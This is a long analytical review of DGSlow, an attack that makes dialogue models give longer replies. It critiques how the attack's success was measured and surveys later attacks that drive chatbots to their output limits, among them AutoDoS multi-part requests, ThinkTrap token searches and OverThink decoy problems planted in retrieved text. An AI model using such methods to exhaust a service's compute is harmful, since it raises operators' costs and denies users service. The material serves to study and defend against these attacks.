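| Blended Skill Talk | T5 | 14.14 | 27.31 | 28.69 | 27.43% | 48.57% | 57.14% |

DGSlow made replies 1.6 to 2.6 times as long. The longest average, 38.82 tokens for T5 on Empathetic Dialogues, is only a few sentences, far short of a reply that never ends. Li and colleagues don't state the output cap, so readers can't tell whether any single reply reached it.

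DGSlow had the highest ASR in all twelve rows, but its lead over NMTSloth was less than five percentage points in eight of them. NMTSloth produced slightly longer replies than DGSlow in one row, BART on Blended Skill Talk. It also lowered BART's BLEU score on Persona-Chat slightly more than DGSlow did (8.96 against 9.32). NMTSloth did well for a method that ignores the reference, since the ASR depends on it.

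Some of the leads are also small in absolute numbers. Li and colleagues don't report margins of error or the number of messages behind each percentage. However, all six attacks on DialoGPT with Persona-Chat have success rates that are exact multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a sample of 60 messages, with 42 successes for DGSlow and 40 for NMTSloth. For BART on the same dataset, the percentages fit a sample of 116, with 112 successes for DGSlow and 111 for NMTSloth. Differences of one or two messages could easily be due to chance. The leads on Blended Skill Talk with DialoGPT and on Empathetic Dialogues with BART are more convincing.

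The four accuracy-based attacks look much weaker than either length attack, but they may be weak baselines. In the ablation on BART, random search did as well as the best of them on Persona-Chat and slightly better on Blended Skill Talk. Beating them is therefore limited evidence that targeting length is a good way to attack accuracy.

DGSlow's clearest advantage over NMTSloth is that its altered messages stayed closer to the originals. Their average cosine similarity to the originals ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the twelve rows, compared with 0.58 to 0.87 for NMTSloth. This probably matters more than a few points of ASR to an attacker who wants the message to look ordinary.

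The figure of 0.58, for BART on Persona-Chat, is inconsistent with the ASR in the same row. A success requires a similarity above 0.7, and NMTSloth supposedly succeeded on 95.69% of messages. Even if the rest had a similarity of −1, the lowest possible value, the average would be about 0.63. Li and colleagues either didn't apply the similarity requirement to NMTSloth here or averaged the similarity over a different set of messages. If they didn't apply it, NMTSloth's true success rate is lower and DGSlow's lead is larger than the table shows.

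These figures can't be compared directly with those from the original tests of NMTSloth and Chatter Attack, which used different tasks.

### How little counts as a success

Any fall in the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR counts as a success because of how Li and colleagues set one threshold, *τ*. If *M* is this average, their formula requires that

*M*(normal reply) − *M*(reply under attack) > *τ*

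With *τ* set to zero, any drop in a reply's average score counts as a successful attack. Suppose that a normal reply scores 18, 30 and 30 out of 100, an average of 26. If the reply under attack scores 18, 30 and 29.7, the average is 25.9 and the attack has succeeded. A drop to 2 would count the same. The reply also doesn't have to be longer, although DGSlow is meant to lengthen it.

Average overlap scores can hide successful attacks. With DialoGPT on Persona-Chat, UAT shortened the average reply from 15.22 tokens to 11.35. The three overlap scores averaged 26.6 without an attack and 26.7 with it, so overall the replies matched their references slightly better, yet UAT's attack success rate (ASR) was 53.33%. Similarly, NMTSloth raised DialoGPT's average score on Empathetic Dialogues from 11.3 to 11.7, with an ASR of 65.45%. If Li and colleagues computed the normal and attacked scores on the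 same messages, the gains on some messages must have outweighed the losses on others in both cases.

An ASR of around 50% may mean very little, because if altering a message only leads to a different reply of equal quality, the new reply will score lower about half the time. Some alterations leave the reply unchanged or fail the similarity check, which would bring the rate below half, but an attack that tries many alterations and keeps the most promising would exceed half more easily. The rates of 64% to 71% for DGSlow on DialoGPT are therefore less impressive than they look, though the rates above 90% for BART and T5 are too high to explain in this way.

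DGSlow lowered the average of the three scores in all twelve rows, by between 1.0 and 8.7 points. But the size of the fall doesn't follow the ASR. For BART on Empathetic Dialogues, which had the highest ASR (98.36%), the average fell only 2.7 points, from 10.0 to 7.3. The largest fall, from 25.3 to 16.6, was for T5 on Persona-Chat, where the ASR was 90.33%. A threshold of several points would have separated substantial changes from trivial ones, and the formula already allows for one.

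Even with a higher threshold, the scores would still measure word overlap, which can be a poor guide to quality. Dinan and colleagues found that a bot could beat every entry in the ConvAI2 competition on F1, another word-overlap score, by always replying "i am you to do and your is like". This string of common words scored 19.6, against 19.5 for the best real chatbot. DGSlow's ASR does not use F1, and two of its three scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L, take some account of word order. But they still reward shared words, and two good replies in open conversation may share hardly any.

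### Attacks built on one model and sent to another

Li and colleagues also used Empathetic Dialogues to test whether messages built on one model would work on another, across all six pairings of their three models.

| Model used to build the message | Model that received it | Normal length | Length after transfer | Length under direct attack | ASR after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | DialoGPT | 14.47 | 20.35 | 24.72 | 55.81% |
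| T5 | DialoGPT | 14.47 | 19.02 | 24.72 | 47.50% |
| DialoGPT | BART | 14.69 | 25.73 | 34.28 | 67.27% |
| T5 | BART | 14.69 | 24.71 | 34.28 | 63.93% |
| DialoGPT | T5 | 15.20 | 23.89 | 38.82 | 47.27% |
| BART | T5 | 15.20 | 24.20 | 38.82 | 52.46% |

The effect on length transferred fairly well between models. Transferred attacks produced between 37% and 57% of the extra tokens that direct attacks did, even though the three models have different designs and were trained on different text. The messages evidently contain something that makes several models write more.

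The evidence that messages built on one model and sent to another also make replies less accurate is weak. Li and colleagues describe the success rates as generally above 50% and point out that BLEU fell in every pairing. But for messages built on BART and sent to T5, it fell only from 7.73 to 7.72. ROUGE-L and METEOR also hardly changed, and the average of the three scores dropped by 0.04 points. T5's replies were nine tokens longer than normal and matched the references about as well, yet the attack success rate for this pairing was 52.46%. Transfers to BART succeeded most often, at 63.93% and 67.27%, but in the ablation on the same dataset, randomly chosen candidates succeeded on BART 52.46% of the time.

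The transfer tests are also small, covering one dataset and three models with fewer than 140 million parameters each. They don't show whether a message built on one of these models would affect a large commercial chatbot.

### Human judgement and repetition

In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the replies that DGSlow causes as typically "irrelevant, lengthy, and repetitive". They measured length, but their overlap scores are at best an indirect measure of relevance, and they report no measure of repetition. They also didn't ask people to rate the replies.

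Researchers had already used both human ratings and automatic scores on these datasets. Zhang and colleagues asked workers to chat with each model and rate its fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5, with 100 conversations per model. Such ratings can disagree with automatic scores. In the ConvAI2 competition, the team that led on every automatic measure came second with human judges, scoring 2.68 out of 4 against the winner's 3.11. Dinan and colleagues tentatively attributed this to the team's bot asking too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for humans. Scores that compare one reply with one reference can't detect this habit.

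Dinan and colleagues measured repetition by counting how often each bot repeated words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases, and what share of its replies were unique. Human replies were unique 99% of the time, and the bots' replies between 53% and 98%. These counts miss repetition in different words, such as when a bot says it likes "watching horror" and then that it loves "watching scary movies". Even so, running them on DGSlow's output would have taken little effort and shown whether the extra tokens added new material or repeated the same phrases.

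Without such measurements, the main evidence for the abstract's description is three sample replies from DialoGPT in a conversation about food. DialoGPT's persona is somebody who talked a lot on IRC, an old internet chat system. One reply under attack is close to the normal reply but adds a sentence about IRC, which is off topic but in character. Another fits the description much better, because it includes "LOL" three times and parts of it make no sense.

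In the remaining sample, though, most people would probably prefer the reply DialoGPT gives under attack. The user has described how to cook salmon. DialoGPT normally replies that it is "not a big fish fan", although it said earlier in the conversation that it loved fish. Under attack, it calls the recipe wonderful, asks what the user likes as a side dish and mentions asparagus fried in olive oil. This reply is longer, friendlier and more relevant, and it doesn't contradict what DialoGPT said before.

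## Whether a longer reply is a worse reply

Li and colleagues argue that forcing a chatbot to give longer replies makes it worse, because longer replies tend to be less relevant to their references and they measure quality by distance from the reference. They wrote that their experiments proved this assumption, because the two attacks that target length (NMTSloth and DGSlow) lowered the overlap scores much more than the four that target accuracy.

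Longer replies usually score lower when compared with a reference reply, but much of the drop comes from how the score is calculated. A lower score is also weak evidence that a reply is worse. When another group of researchers made a chatbot write longer replies without changing anything else, people strongly preferred the longer ones.

### How extra words lower the scores

BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR all depend on the words a reply shares with its reference. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reply, and recall is the same number divided by the number of words in the reference. If a reply gets longer without gaining any shared words, its recall stays the same and its precision falls.

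Suppose a reference has 12 words and a 15-word reply shares six of them, in the same order. Precision is 6/15, or 0.40, and recall is 6/12, or 0.50. If the chatbot adds ten words that aren't in the reference, precision falls to 6/25, or 0.24, although the first 15 words haven't changed.

ROUGE-L, in its usual form, gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

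The 2005 version of METEOR, which Li and colleagues cite, gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

weighted mean = 10 × precision × recall / (recall + 9 × precision)

| | 15-word reply | Same reply with ten unrelated words added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.24 | −40% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | −27% |
| METEOR's weighted mean | 0.49 | 0.45 | −8% |

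METEOR also penalizes a reply when the shared words come in many short pieces. Words added at the end don't affect this penalty, so the full METEOR score falls by the same 8%.

BLEU behaves much like precision because it usually takes the geometric mean of four precisions, for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words. A 15-word reply contains 15 single words, 14 pairs, 13 triples and 12 sequences of four. A 25-word reply contains 25, 24, 23 and 22. If the number of matches stays the same, the four precisions fall by between 40% and 45%, and BLEU falls by 43%.

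Extra words can raise the BLEU score of a very short reply, because BLEU penalizes replies shorter than their reference. A 12-word reply compared with a 15-word reference loses 22% of its score this way. Adding three words would remove the penalty.

Added words that don't appear in the reference lower the scores by the same amount whether they are a good question, a joke or nonsense. Li and colleagues count any fall in the average score as a success, so an attack that only made a chatbot add the user's name to its normal reply would usually succeed by their measure.

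### The same effect in DGSlow's results

If a longer reply shares as many words with its reference as the normal reply did, its precision falls in inverse proportion to its length. On Blended Skill Talk, DGSlow lengthened DialoGPT's average reply from 16.05 tokens to 25.54, which should lower precision by 37%. BLEU fell by the same percentage, from 14.54 to 9.14.

The table shows this comparison for all twelve pairings of dataset and model. Li and colleagues did not make this calculation, which uses published averages. It is rough because BLEU isn't the same as precision, and average lengths only approximate what happened in individual replies.

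| Dataset | Model | Change in precision expected from length alone | Change in BLEU | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Skill Talk | DialoGPT | −37% | −37% | −5% |
| Blended Skill Talk | BART | −36% | −40% | −5% |
| Blended Skill Talk | T5 | −51% | −35% | −11% |
| Persona-Chat | DialoGPT | −41% | −15% | −8% |
| Persona-Chat | BART | −57% | −49% | +3% |
| Persona-Chat | T5 | −59% | −51% | −11% |
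| ConvAI2 | DialoGPT | −57% | −9% | −43% |
| ConvAI2 | BART | −55% | −47% | −13% |
| ConvAI2 | T5 | −41% | −24% | −17% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | DialoGPT | −41% | −3% | −15% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | BART | −57% | −48% | −11% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | T5 | −61% | −48% | −4% |

BLEU fell by less than would be expected from the extra length in ten of the twelve rows, by the expected amount in one, and by slightly more in the other, BART on Blended Skill Talk. Except in that last row, the fall is no larger than it would be if the chatbots had given their normal replies and then kept talking.

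The comparison between attacks has the same problem. For T5 on Persona-Chat, the four accuracy-based attacks made replies slightly longer. The added length alone would lower precision by 10% to 18%, and BLEU fell by 10% to 16%. NMTSloth made replies much longer, which would lower precision by 57%, and BLEU fell by 51%. Ranking the six attacks by BLEU gives almost the same order as ranking them by reply length. Li and colleagues took this pattern as proof that longer outputs are less accurate, but the arithmetic would produce it even if the attacks only added words.

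DialoGPT's replies on the other three datasets are harder to explain. On Empathetic Dialogues they became 71% longer, but BLEU fell by only 3%. For the drop to be that small, the extra text would have to match the references nearly as often as the normal text did, which is odd if the extra text was irrelevant. The drop may be small partly because the normal replies were shorter than their references, so the extra words removed BLEU's penalty for short replies.

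METEOR changed much less than BLEU in most rows, as expected of a score that depends mainly on recall. In the worked example, doubling the reply's length would lower METEOR by 11%, and in ten of the twelve rows it fell by 4% to 17%. For BART on Persona-Chat, METEOR rose even though the average reply grew from 13.65 tokens to 31.94, probably because the longer replies included more of the reference.

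The 43% fall in METEOR for DialoGPT on ConvAI2 is an exception, but length can't be the main cause. All six attacks lowered the score by at least 30% there, including TextBugger, which added only about half a token to the average reply.

Replies under attack may still have lost some of what was good about the normal ones. A longer reply picks up some matches by chance, on words like "I", "you" and "to", and these can hide the loss of more important matches. Length also doesn't explain one of Li and colleagues' results. When they raised the number of messages that DGSlow keeps after each round from three to five, replies grew only from 18.91 tokens to 19.15, but BLEU fell by 20%, from 11.27 to 9.03. The extra length alone predicts a fall of about 1%. The larger fall may be because DGSlow also searches for messages that make the reference less likely.

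### Whether a lower score means a worse reply

A lower score can be misleading, as two of the sample replies printed by Li and colleagues show. In one, which mentions IRC, DialoGPT writes 17 words close to its normal reply and then adds 18 more. If none of the added words were in the reference, precision would roughly halve, even though the user still gets the normal answer.

The reply about side dishes is arguably better than the normal one. It has 21 words to the normal reply's 14, and the two share only "what" and "eat". If an attacker used the normal reply as the reference, the side-dish reply would score close to zero, and the attack would look very successful.

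In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested how well overlap scores agree with human judgement. They asked 25 volunteers to read parts of conversations and rate one possible reply to each, from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Each volunteer rated 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 to technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The replies came from people, models and random lines of other conversations, so they varied widely in quality.

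On Twitter, the rank correlation between the scores and the human ratings was 0.34 for the usual form of BLEU, 0.19 for METEOR and 0.12 for ROUGE, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Ubuntu, none of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. The volunteers agreed with each other much more closely. When Liu and colleagues split them at random into two groups, the correlation between the two groups' ratings was about 0.95 on both datasets.

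One of their examples shows how a good reply can get a low score. Somebody on Twitter has just learned how many people a stadium can hold. The reference reply thanks the other person for the information and wishes them a great evening, while the proposed reply is "makes sense. thanks!" Both are sensible, but they have almost no words in common.

Liu and colleagues also compared Twitter replies that were close to their reference in length with those that differed from it by about six words or more. In the second group, average BLEU for single words was 41% lower (0.10, against 0.17 in the first) and METEOR was 13% lower. The average human rating was 2.66 in the first group and 2.57 in the second, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

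This is limited evidence against using BLEU to show that longer replies are worse. The group with large differences included replies that were too short as well as too long, and 100 replies in total may be too few to detect a modest effect of length on human ratings. The replies were also of ordinary length, so the result doesn't apply to a chatbot that repeats one sentence until it reaches the cap.

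Li and colleagues could have avoided some of these problems by using a language model as a judge, although such judges were new at the time. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 models as judges of dialogue. The models rated each reply separately for relevance, clarity, specificity and interest, using the conversation but no reference reply. For single replies, the best open model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the benchmark ratings, and ChatGPT did better. Some benchmark ratings came from GPT-4 because human ones were missing, so these figures don't only measure agreement with people. Even so, separate ratings would be useful for replies like the one about IRC, which might lose points for relevance but not for clarity.

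### Forcing a chatbot to write more

The best evidence on whether forced length lowers quality comes from an attempt to improve a chatbot. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, blocked the end-of-sequence (EOS) token of a 2.7-billion-parameter model until its reply reached a minimum length. Over-length attacks also suppress EOS, but this experiment left the conversation and the model's weights unchanged, so any difference in quality must have come from the change in when the model could stop.

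Roller and colleagues had the chatbot talk to itself with and without a minimum reply length. They showed people pairs of these conversations and asked which speaker they would rather have a long conversation with. People compared each version that had a minimum with the version that had none about 140 times.

| Minimum length | Preferred the version with a minimum | Preferred the version without |
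|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% | 48% |
| 10 tokens | 68% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 83% | 17% |
| 40 tokens | 82% | 18% |

In chats with people, a minimum length of 20 tokens raised the average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, a 2.2-fold increase that is about as large as the one DGSlow caused. The two studies used similar conversations, since Roller and colleagues trained their model partly on ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues and Blended Skill Talk. DGSlow's evaluation would probably have counted the increase in length as damage, but it made the chatbot much more popular.

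The longer replies also did better when the chatbot talked to people. Roller and colleagues collected 100 conversations per version and had judges compare them with conversations by Meena, a rival chatbot from Google. Judges preferred the Roller chatbot 50% of the time when it had no minimum reply length, and 75% of the time when its replies had to be at least 20 tokens long. When judges compared it with conversations between two people, the minimum raised their preference for the chatbot from 21% to 49%.

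People also wrote more when the chatbot had a minimum reply length, averaging 16.3 tokens per message compared with 11.3 when it had none. Roller and colleagues take this as a sign of interest, since typing takes effort, but people may also match the length of the messages they receive.

The benefit of longer replies in this experiment seems to level off, since a minimum of 40 tokens did about as well against no minimum as a minimum of 20 did. The chatbot's normal replies were also unusually short, at about half the 18.0 tokens that people averaged when talking to each other. At some length people would presumably start to prefer shorter replies, but the experiment didn't go that far. Average replies under DGSlow ranged from 22 to 39 tokens, so some of them may have passed the best length for small talk. The token counts in the two studies aren't exactly comparable, because the models divide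 text differently.

The judges also rated how engaging the chatbot was, which is not the same as being right. Roller and colleagues warn that their conversations started with "Hi!" and mostly stayed on shallow topics, where factual errors rarely come up. They found that longer replies were more detailed, but the chatbot still overused stock phrases such as "do you like" and "lot of fun". People who saw only one short conversation at a time had little chance to get bored of these phrases.

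Unlike a minimum length requirement, DGSlow changes the user's message and steers the chatbot away from the reference reply. Its longer replies could therefore be worse than those Roller and colleagues obtained. If so, the cause would be the attack's effect on their content rather than their length.

### When raters and judges prefer length

A preference for longer replies can also distort comparisons between chatbots. In an early test by Roller and colleagues, judges preferred a system that picked replies from a stored collection over a small model that wrote its own, by 67% to 33%. After the researchers required the small model's replies to be at least 20 tokens long, it won by 71% to 29%. The early test used conversations between two copies of a chatbot and the later one used conversations with people, but Roller and colleagues describe the longer replies as the main difference between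 the tests.

Length-controlled evaluation tries to remove the effect of length on ratings. Researchers can compare only replies of similar length, set a length limit for all replies, or estimate how much length affects the ratings and subtract it. For replies produced under attack, such a correction would stop a judge's preference for detail from hiding a loss of quality. It could also hide damage if the extra length was itself the problem, as when a user asked for a one-line answer. Reporting results with and without the correction would therefore be more useful than reporting either alone.

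Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, had to control for length when they scored summaries with a language model. The scoring model checks how many of the important points a summary covers and whether it cites the right documents. Longer summaries have more room to cover points, so they tend to score higher. They told the models writing the summaries to use at most 300 words, and shortened any longer summary to that limit before scoring it.

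### Length in tasks with a right answer

Unlike small talk, many requests to chatbots have a right answer. Laban and Hayashi studied six tasks: writing code, writing database queries, choosing commands for software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. They split each request into several pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For a maths problem, the user might begin with the question and give the numbers over the next few messages.

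They ran each of 15 models ten times on every request and sorted the ten conversations by the average length of the model's replies. The table shows the average score, out of 100, for the shortest, middle and longest fifths.

| Task | Shortest replies | Middle | Longest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Maths | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
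| Tool commands | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Table descriptions | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

The longest replies scored lower than the shortest in five of the six tasks. Each comparison was between replies from the same model to the same request, so hard questions that need long answers can't explain the pattern. This makes it better evidence than a comparison between different models or different questions. But Laban and Hayashi didn't control how long the replies were, so something else could have made some replies both longer and worse.

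Part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Laban and Hayashi score table descriptions with BLEU, which falls when a description includes extra words, even accurate ones. They shorten summaries of more than 300 words by removing the same proportion of words from every bullet point, so a long summary would lose some of its content before the judge saw it. The scores for code, maths and database queries don't have this problem, because they depend on whether the answer works or is correct.

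For those three tasks, failure might cause longer replies. A conversation continued until the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Models' later attempts at code and database queries were longer than their first ones, because they tended to build on earlier wrong attempts instead of discarding them. Failed conversations would therefore include more of these long, late replies, and their average reply would be longer even if length did no harm.

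Long replies may also be a sign of guessing. A model can ask for a missing number in one sentence, but if it guesses the number, it writes a full solution. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

Laban and Hayashi suggest that longer replies do harm because they contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as part of the user's request. This is plausible, since a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its later input. If it is right, an attack that forces a long reply early in a conversation could make later answers worse. But the harm would come from the assumptions, so a long reply that repeated the user's requirements might do no damage.

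The tool-command task, the exception among the six, shows that replies can also be too short. Each request has several parts, and the model has to combine the commands for all of them. A very short reply may leave out a command, though Laban and Hayashi don't test this explanation.

Laban and Hayashi's data also include long answers that were correct. Correct programs from these conversations averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model received the whole request at once. Correct database queries were 14% longer. Laban and Hayashi see the extra length as a hint of lower quality, although the longer programs passed the same tests. A programmer might agree with them, since unnecessary code is harder to maintain.

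Comparing models gives little support for the idea that longer replies are worse. The two models that the paper classes as reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies 33% longer on average than the other 13 models did. When the request arrived in pieces, the two reasoning models kept about 62% of their single-message performance, and the others kept about 61%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such conversations differently.

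Laban and Hayashi add that long replies are bad for users because they take longer to read, but their users were simulated, and they didn't measure how users felt about long replies. People in Roller and colleagues' study preferred longer replies, but those were only about 20 tokens long. Neither study shows how people react to several screens of text when they wanted a short answer.

### Length and factual errors

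Longer replies usually contain more factual claims, and so more chances to be wrong. Suppose each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false. A reply with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with 50 claims has about a 64% chance, even though the chatbot is equally reliable per claim in both cases.

If the error rate stays at 2% per claim, the effect of a longer reply depends on how people use it. Somebody who copies all 50 claims from a long reply into a report is much more likely to pass on an error than with a shorter reply, but the risk is still 2% for somebody who looks up only one claim. To show that forced length makes a chatbot less truthful, researchers would need to find that the error rate per claim rises.

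The rate of false claims could rise if a chatbot that can't stop runs out of things it knows and starts making things up. It could also stay the same, or the extra text might contain no new claims, as when a model repeats itself. DGSlow's tests can't distinguish these cases, because small talk contains few checkable claims and overlap scores don't measure truth. Roller and colleagues found it easy to provoke their chatbot into factual errors, but they don't report whether a higher minimum length led to more of them.

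### What length can and can't measure

Longer replies cost the operator more and make the user wait longer, so an attack that lengthens them has succeeded as an availability attack even if the answers stay correct, as they do with RA-ICA.

Length is a useful warning of poor quality when a reply is far longer than the request could need. If someone asks for the sum of two numbers and the reply reaches a cap of several thousand tokens, something has probably gone wrong, most likely a repetition loop or irrelevant text. An increase from 15 tokens to 26, like the one DGSlow caused in DialoGPT on Persona-Chat, gives almost no information about quality by itself.

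Researchers could separate the effects with two fairly simple tests. First, they could cut each reply produced under attack to the length of the normal reply and score it again. In the worked example above, this would raise precision from 0.24 back to 0.40 and show that only the added words had lowered the score. If the shortened reply still scored badly, the attack would have changed the opening too, though human raters would need to judge whether the change made it worse. Second, researchers could add unrelated text to normal replies until they were as long as those produced under attack. If their scores fell as much, the attack would affect scores no more than padding does.

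Repetition counts like those from the ConvAI2 competition would help detect loops. For conversation, people could compare normal replies with replies produced under attack, without knowing which is which, and rate relevance separately from enjoyment. For tasks with a right answer, researchers could report accuracy alongside the number of tokens. A correct reply that is ten times too long would then count as a cost to the operator, not an error.

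To find out whether length itself causes errors, researchers would have to vary it deliberately. Roller and colleagues did this for small talk without measuring correctness, and Laban and Hayashi measured correctness but let each model decide how much to write. Researchers could repeat Laban and Hayashi's code and maths tasks with randomly assigned minimum lengths. If success rates fell as the minimum rose, even for replies that made no early guesses, that would be good evidence that forced length makes answers worse.

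## Driving current chatbots to their output limit

The longest average reply in the DGSlow experiments was 39 tokens. Attacks since 2024 have made commercial chatbots write replies of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, partly because operators now allow replies that long. In tests from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could write up to 16,384 tokens in one reply, about 30 times the usual limit of the translation models that Chen and colleagues examined for NMTSloth.

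DialoGPT could only continue a conversation, so an attacker had to search for words that happened to make it say more. Newer chatbots also follow instructions, so an attacker can simply ask for something that requires a long reply. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried several plain requests of this kind in *Crabs*. When they asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to count, it wrote 6,578 tokens on average, out of a possible 8,192. GPT-4o-mini wrote only 112 tokens when asked to count, but 3,395 when asked to repeat something.

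Many newer models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before giving a visible answer. Users often can't see these tokens, but the operator still has to compute them. A hard problem may need thousands, so a long run of reasoning isn't a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

### Suppressing EOS or forcing repetition

Geiping and colleagues (2024) extended the older approach to large chatbots in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*. As Miao and colleagues describe it, the attacker looks for a prefix that makes the model begin its reply by repeating a two-word greeting 24 times. By then, the model may be caught in a loop and keep repeating by itself.

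This is a white-box attack. Its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token of the prefix. It then tries a random batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Unlike DGSlow, it doesn't require the text to stay readable.

Engorgio (Dong and colleagues, 2025) also needs the model's weights but targets EOS directly. According to Gu and colleagues, it made open models write about 2 to 13 times as much as normal, typically reaching over 90% of the cap. Finding one prompt for LLaMA-7B took about 165 seconds on a single high-end processor, and the attacker could then reuse the prompt. On models fine-tuned from the same base model, the increase was only 1.5 to 2.5 times.

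Other researchers got weaker results from attacks of this type. In LoopLLM's tests, attacks that suppress EOS reached only about 20% of the cap. When Miao and colleagues ran Engorgio on three newer reasoning models, it made the average output 1.2 to 3.6 times as long. Geiping and colleagues' attack shortened QwQ-32B's average output on all three sets of maths problems. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's attack carefully, so these reruns may understate what the attacks can do. They still suggest that neither Engorgio nor Geiping and colleagues' attack works equally well on every model.

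### Requests with too many parts

*Crabs*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduces AutoDoS, an attack that sends a chatbot a request with so many parts that a full answer reaches the output limit. The attacker needs to see only the chatbot's replies. To build the request, one language model splits a broad question into smaller ones, removes those that overlap and splits the rest again. A second model summarizes how well the chatbot's reply covered the parts, and the first model uses that summary to revise the instructions.

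Tests of AutoDoS covered 11 models from six families: GPT, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Ministral. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reached their output cap of 16,384 tokens, and the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral models reached their cap of 8,192. Replies to the attack were more than seven times as long as replies to ordinary requests, and eight to ten times as long for the GPT models.

A request built for one model often worked on another, but not always. One built for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made GPT-4o produce 16,384 tokens, but GPT-4o-mini produced 10. The wording also matters a great deal. The request specifies a modest length, which the model greatly exceeds. When Zhang and colleagues raised this length from 400 to 1,600, GPT-4o's output fell from 16,384 tokens to 10.

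Covering every part of an AutoDoS request takes a long reply, so the attack doesn't need to interfere with how the model stops. A student who wants a complete study guide might send a similar request. However, the attacker has to write more. In a later comparison, *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported that AutoDoS requests were about 2,500 tokens long and drew average outputs of 8,200 to 11,200 tokens.

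### Keeping a model reasoning

Other attacks try to make a model work on a problem for as long as possible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for inputs of 20 tokens that draw the longest output, using only the text that a service returns. (They are a different team from the one behind DGSlow.)

Models represent each token as a list of several thousand numbers, so a direct search over 20 tokens would have to adjust tens of thousands of numbers. ThinkTrap adjusts only 20 numbers and uses a fixed random matrix to expand them into a full set. It then picks the nearest real token at each position from the vocabulary of an open model. An evolutionary method tries a batch of candidates and concentrates the next batch around those that draw the longest output.

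ThinkTrap tested eight models in June and July 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a small Llama model that doesn't write reasoning tokens. It capped output at 4,096 tokens and reports that its search for prompts could reach the cap on every model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two others, the search needed no more than 10,000 output tokens, which cost about 10 cents for Gemini and 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1. On a self-hosted server, sending no more than ten prompts a minute cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

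A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two replies of 4,096 tokens and part of a third, so ThinkTrap's search can't have learned much before it succeeded. Almost any meaningless string of 20 tokens may make some of these models write at length. A comparison with random strings would have shown whether this is true, but Li and colleagues compared ThinkTrap only with hard questions and two older search methods.

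A cap of 4,096 tokens is also low for a reasoning model. In Miao and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B averaged 3,007 tokens on ordinary competition problems with no attack. Reaching 4,096 is therefore weak evidence of the "infinite thinking" in ThinkTrap's subtitle. Under a cap of 32,768, however, some prompts kept a model on the ThinkTrap team's own server running for about four minutes.

Prompts built for one Llama model drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models. They worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning examples. Li and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from this fine-tuning rather than the models' shared design.

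Wang and colleagues give the model a problem that makes no sense. Their program splits maths problems into premises and questions, then swaps, deletes or adds pieces, so a question about apples may follow facts about trains. It keeps the versions that produce the longest reasoning and the most words of hesitation or self-correction. The search needed about 60 queries per model.

The effect varied widely. On competition maths, DeepSeek-R1's average output rose from 355 tokens to 8,817, Qwen3-Thinking's from 3,618 to 13,007, and OpenAI o3's from 416 to 1,618. On simple word problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 455 to 594. Many of the altered problems presumably have no answer, so the ideal reply would be one short sentence saying so, but the attack exploits models' failure to stop trying to solve them.

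Counting hesitation words as well as length seems to help the search. In one set of tests on competition maths, searching for length alone produced an average of 6,258 tokens, and searching for hesitation words alone produced 7,996. Combining the two, with 70% of the weight on length, produced 18,315.

Gu and colleagues describe two further attacks on reasoning. ReasoningBomb, a black-box attack that uses short prompts, drew 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions. OverThink plants decoy problems in public text that a chatbot reads while answering a user's question. It made the model generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, though the answers stayed correct. The increases were again smaller in reruns by Miao and colleagues, where four versions of OverThink raised a small DeepSeek model's average output on school arithmetic from 424 tokens to between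 500 and 851.

### Why a short target is easier

Miao and colleagues designed Chatter Attack to avoid the difficulty of getting a chatbot to produce a long target text in full. Chatbots pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies, and a single unexpected token can change the rest of a reply. The probability of a whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token phrase comes out in full 59% of the time. A greeting repeated 24 times takes at least 48 tokens, so it comes out in full at most 0.6% of the time.

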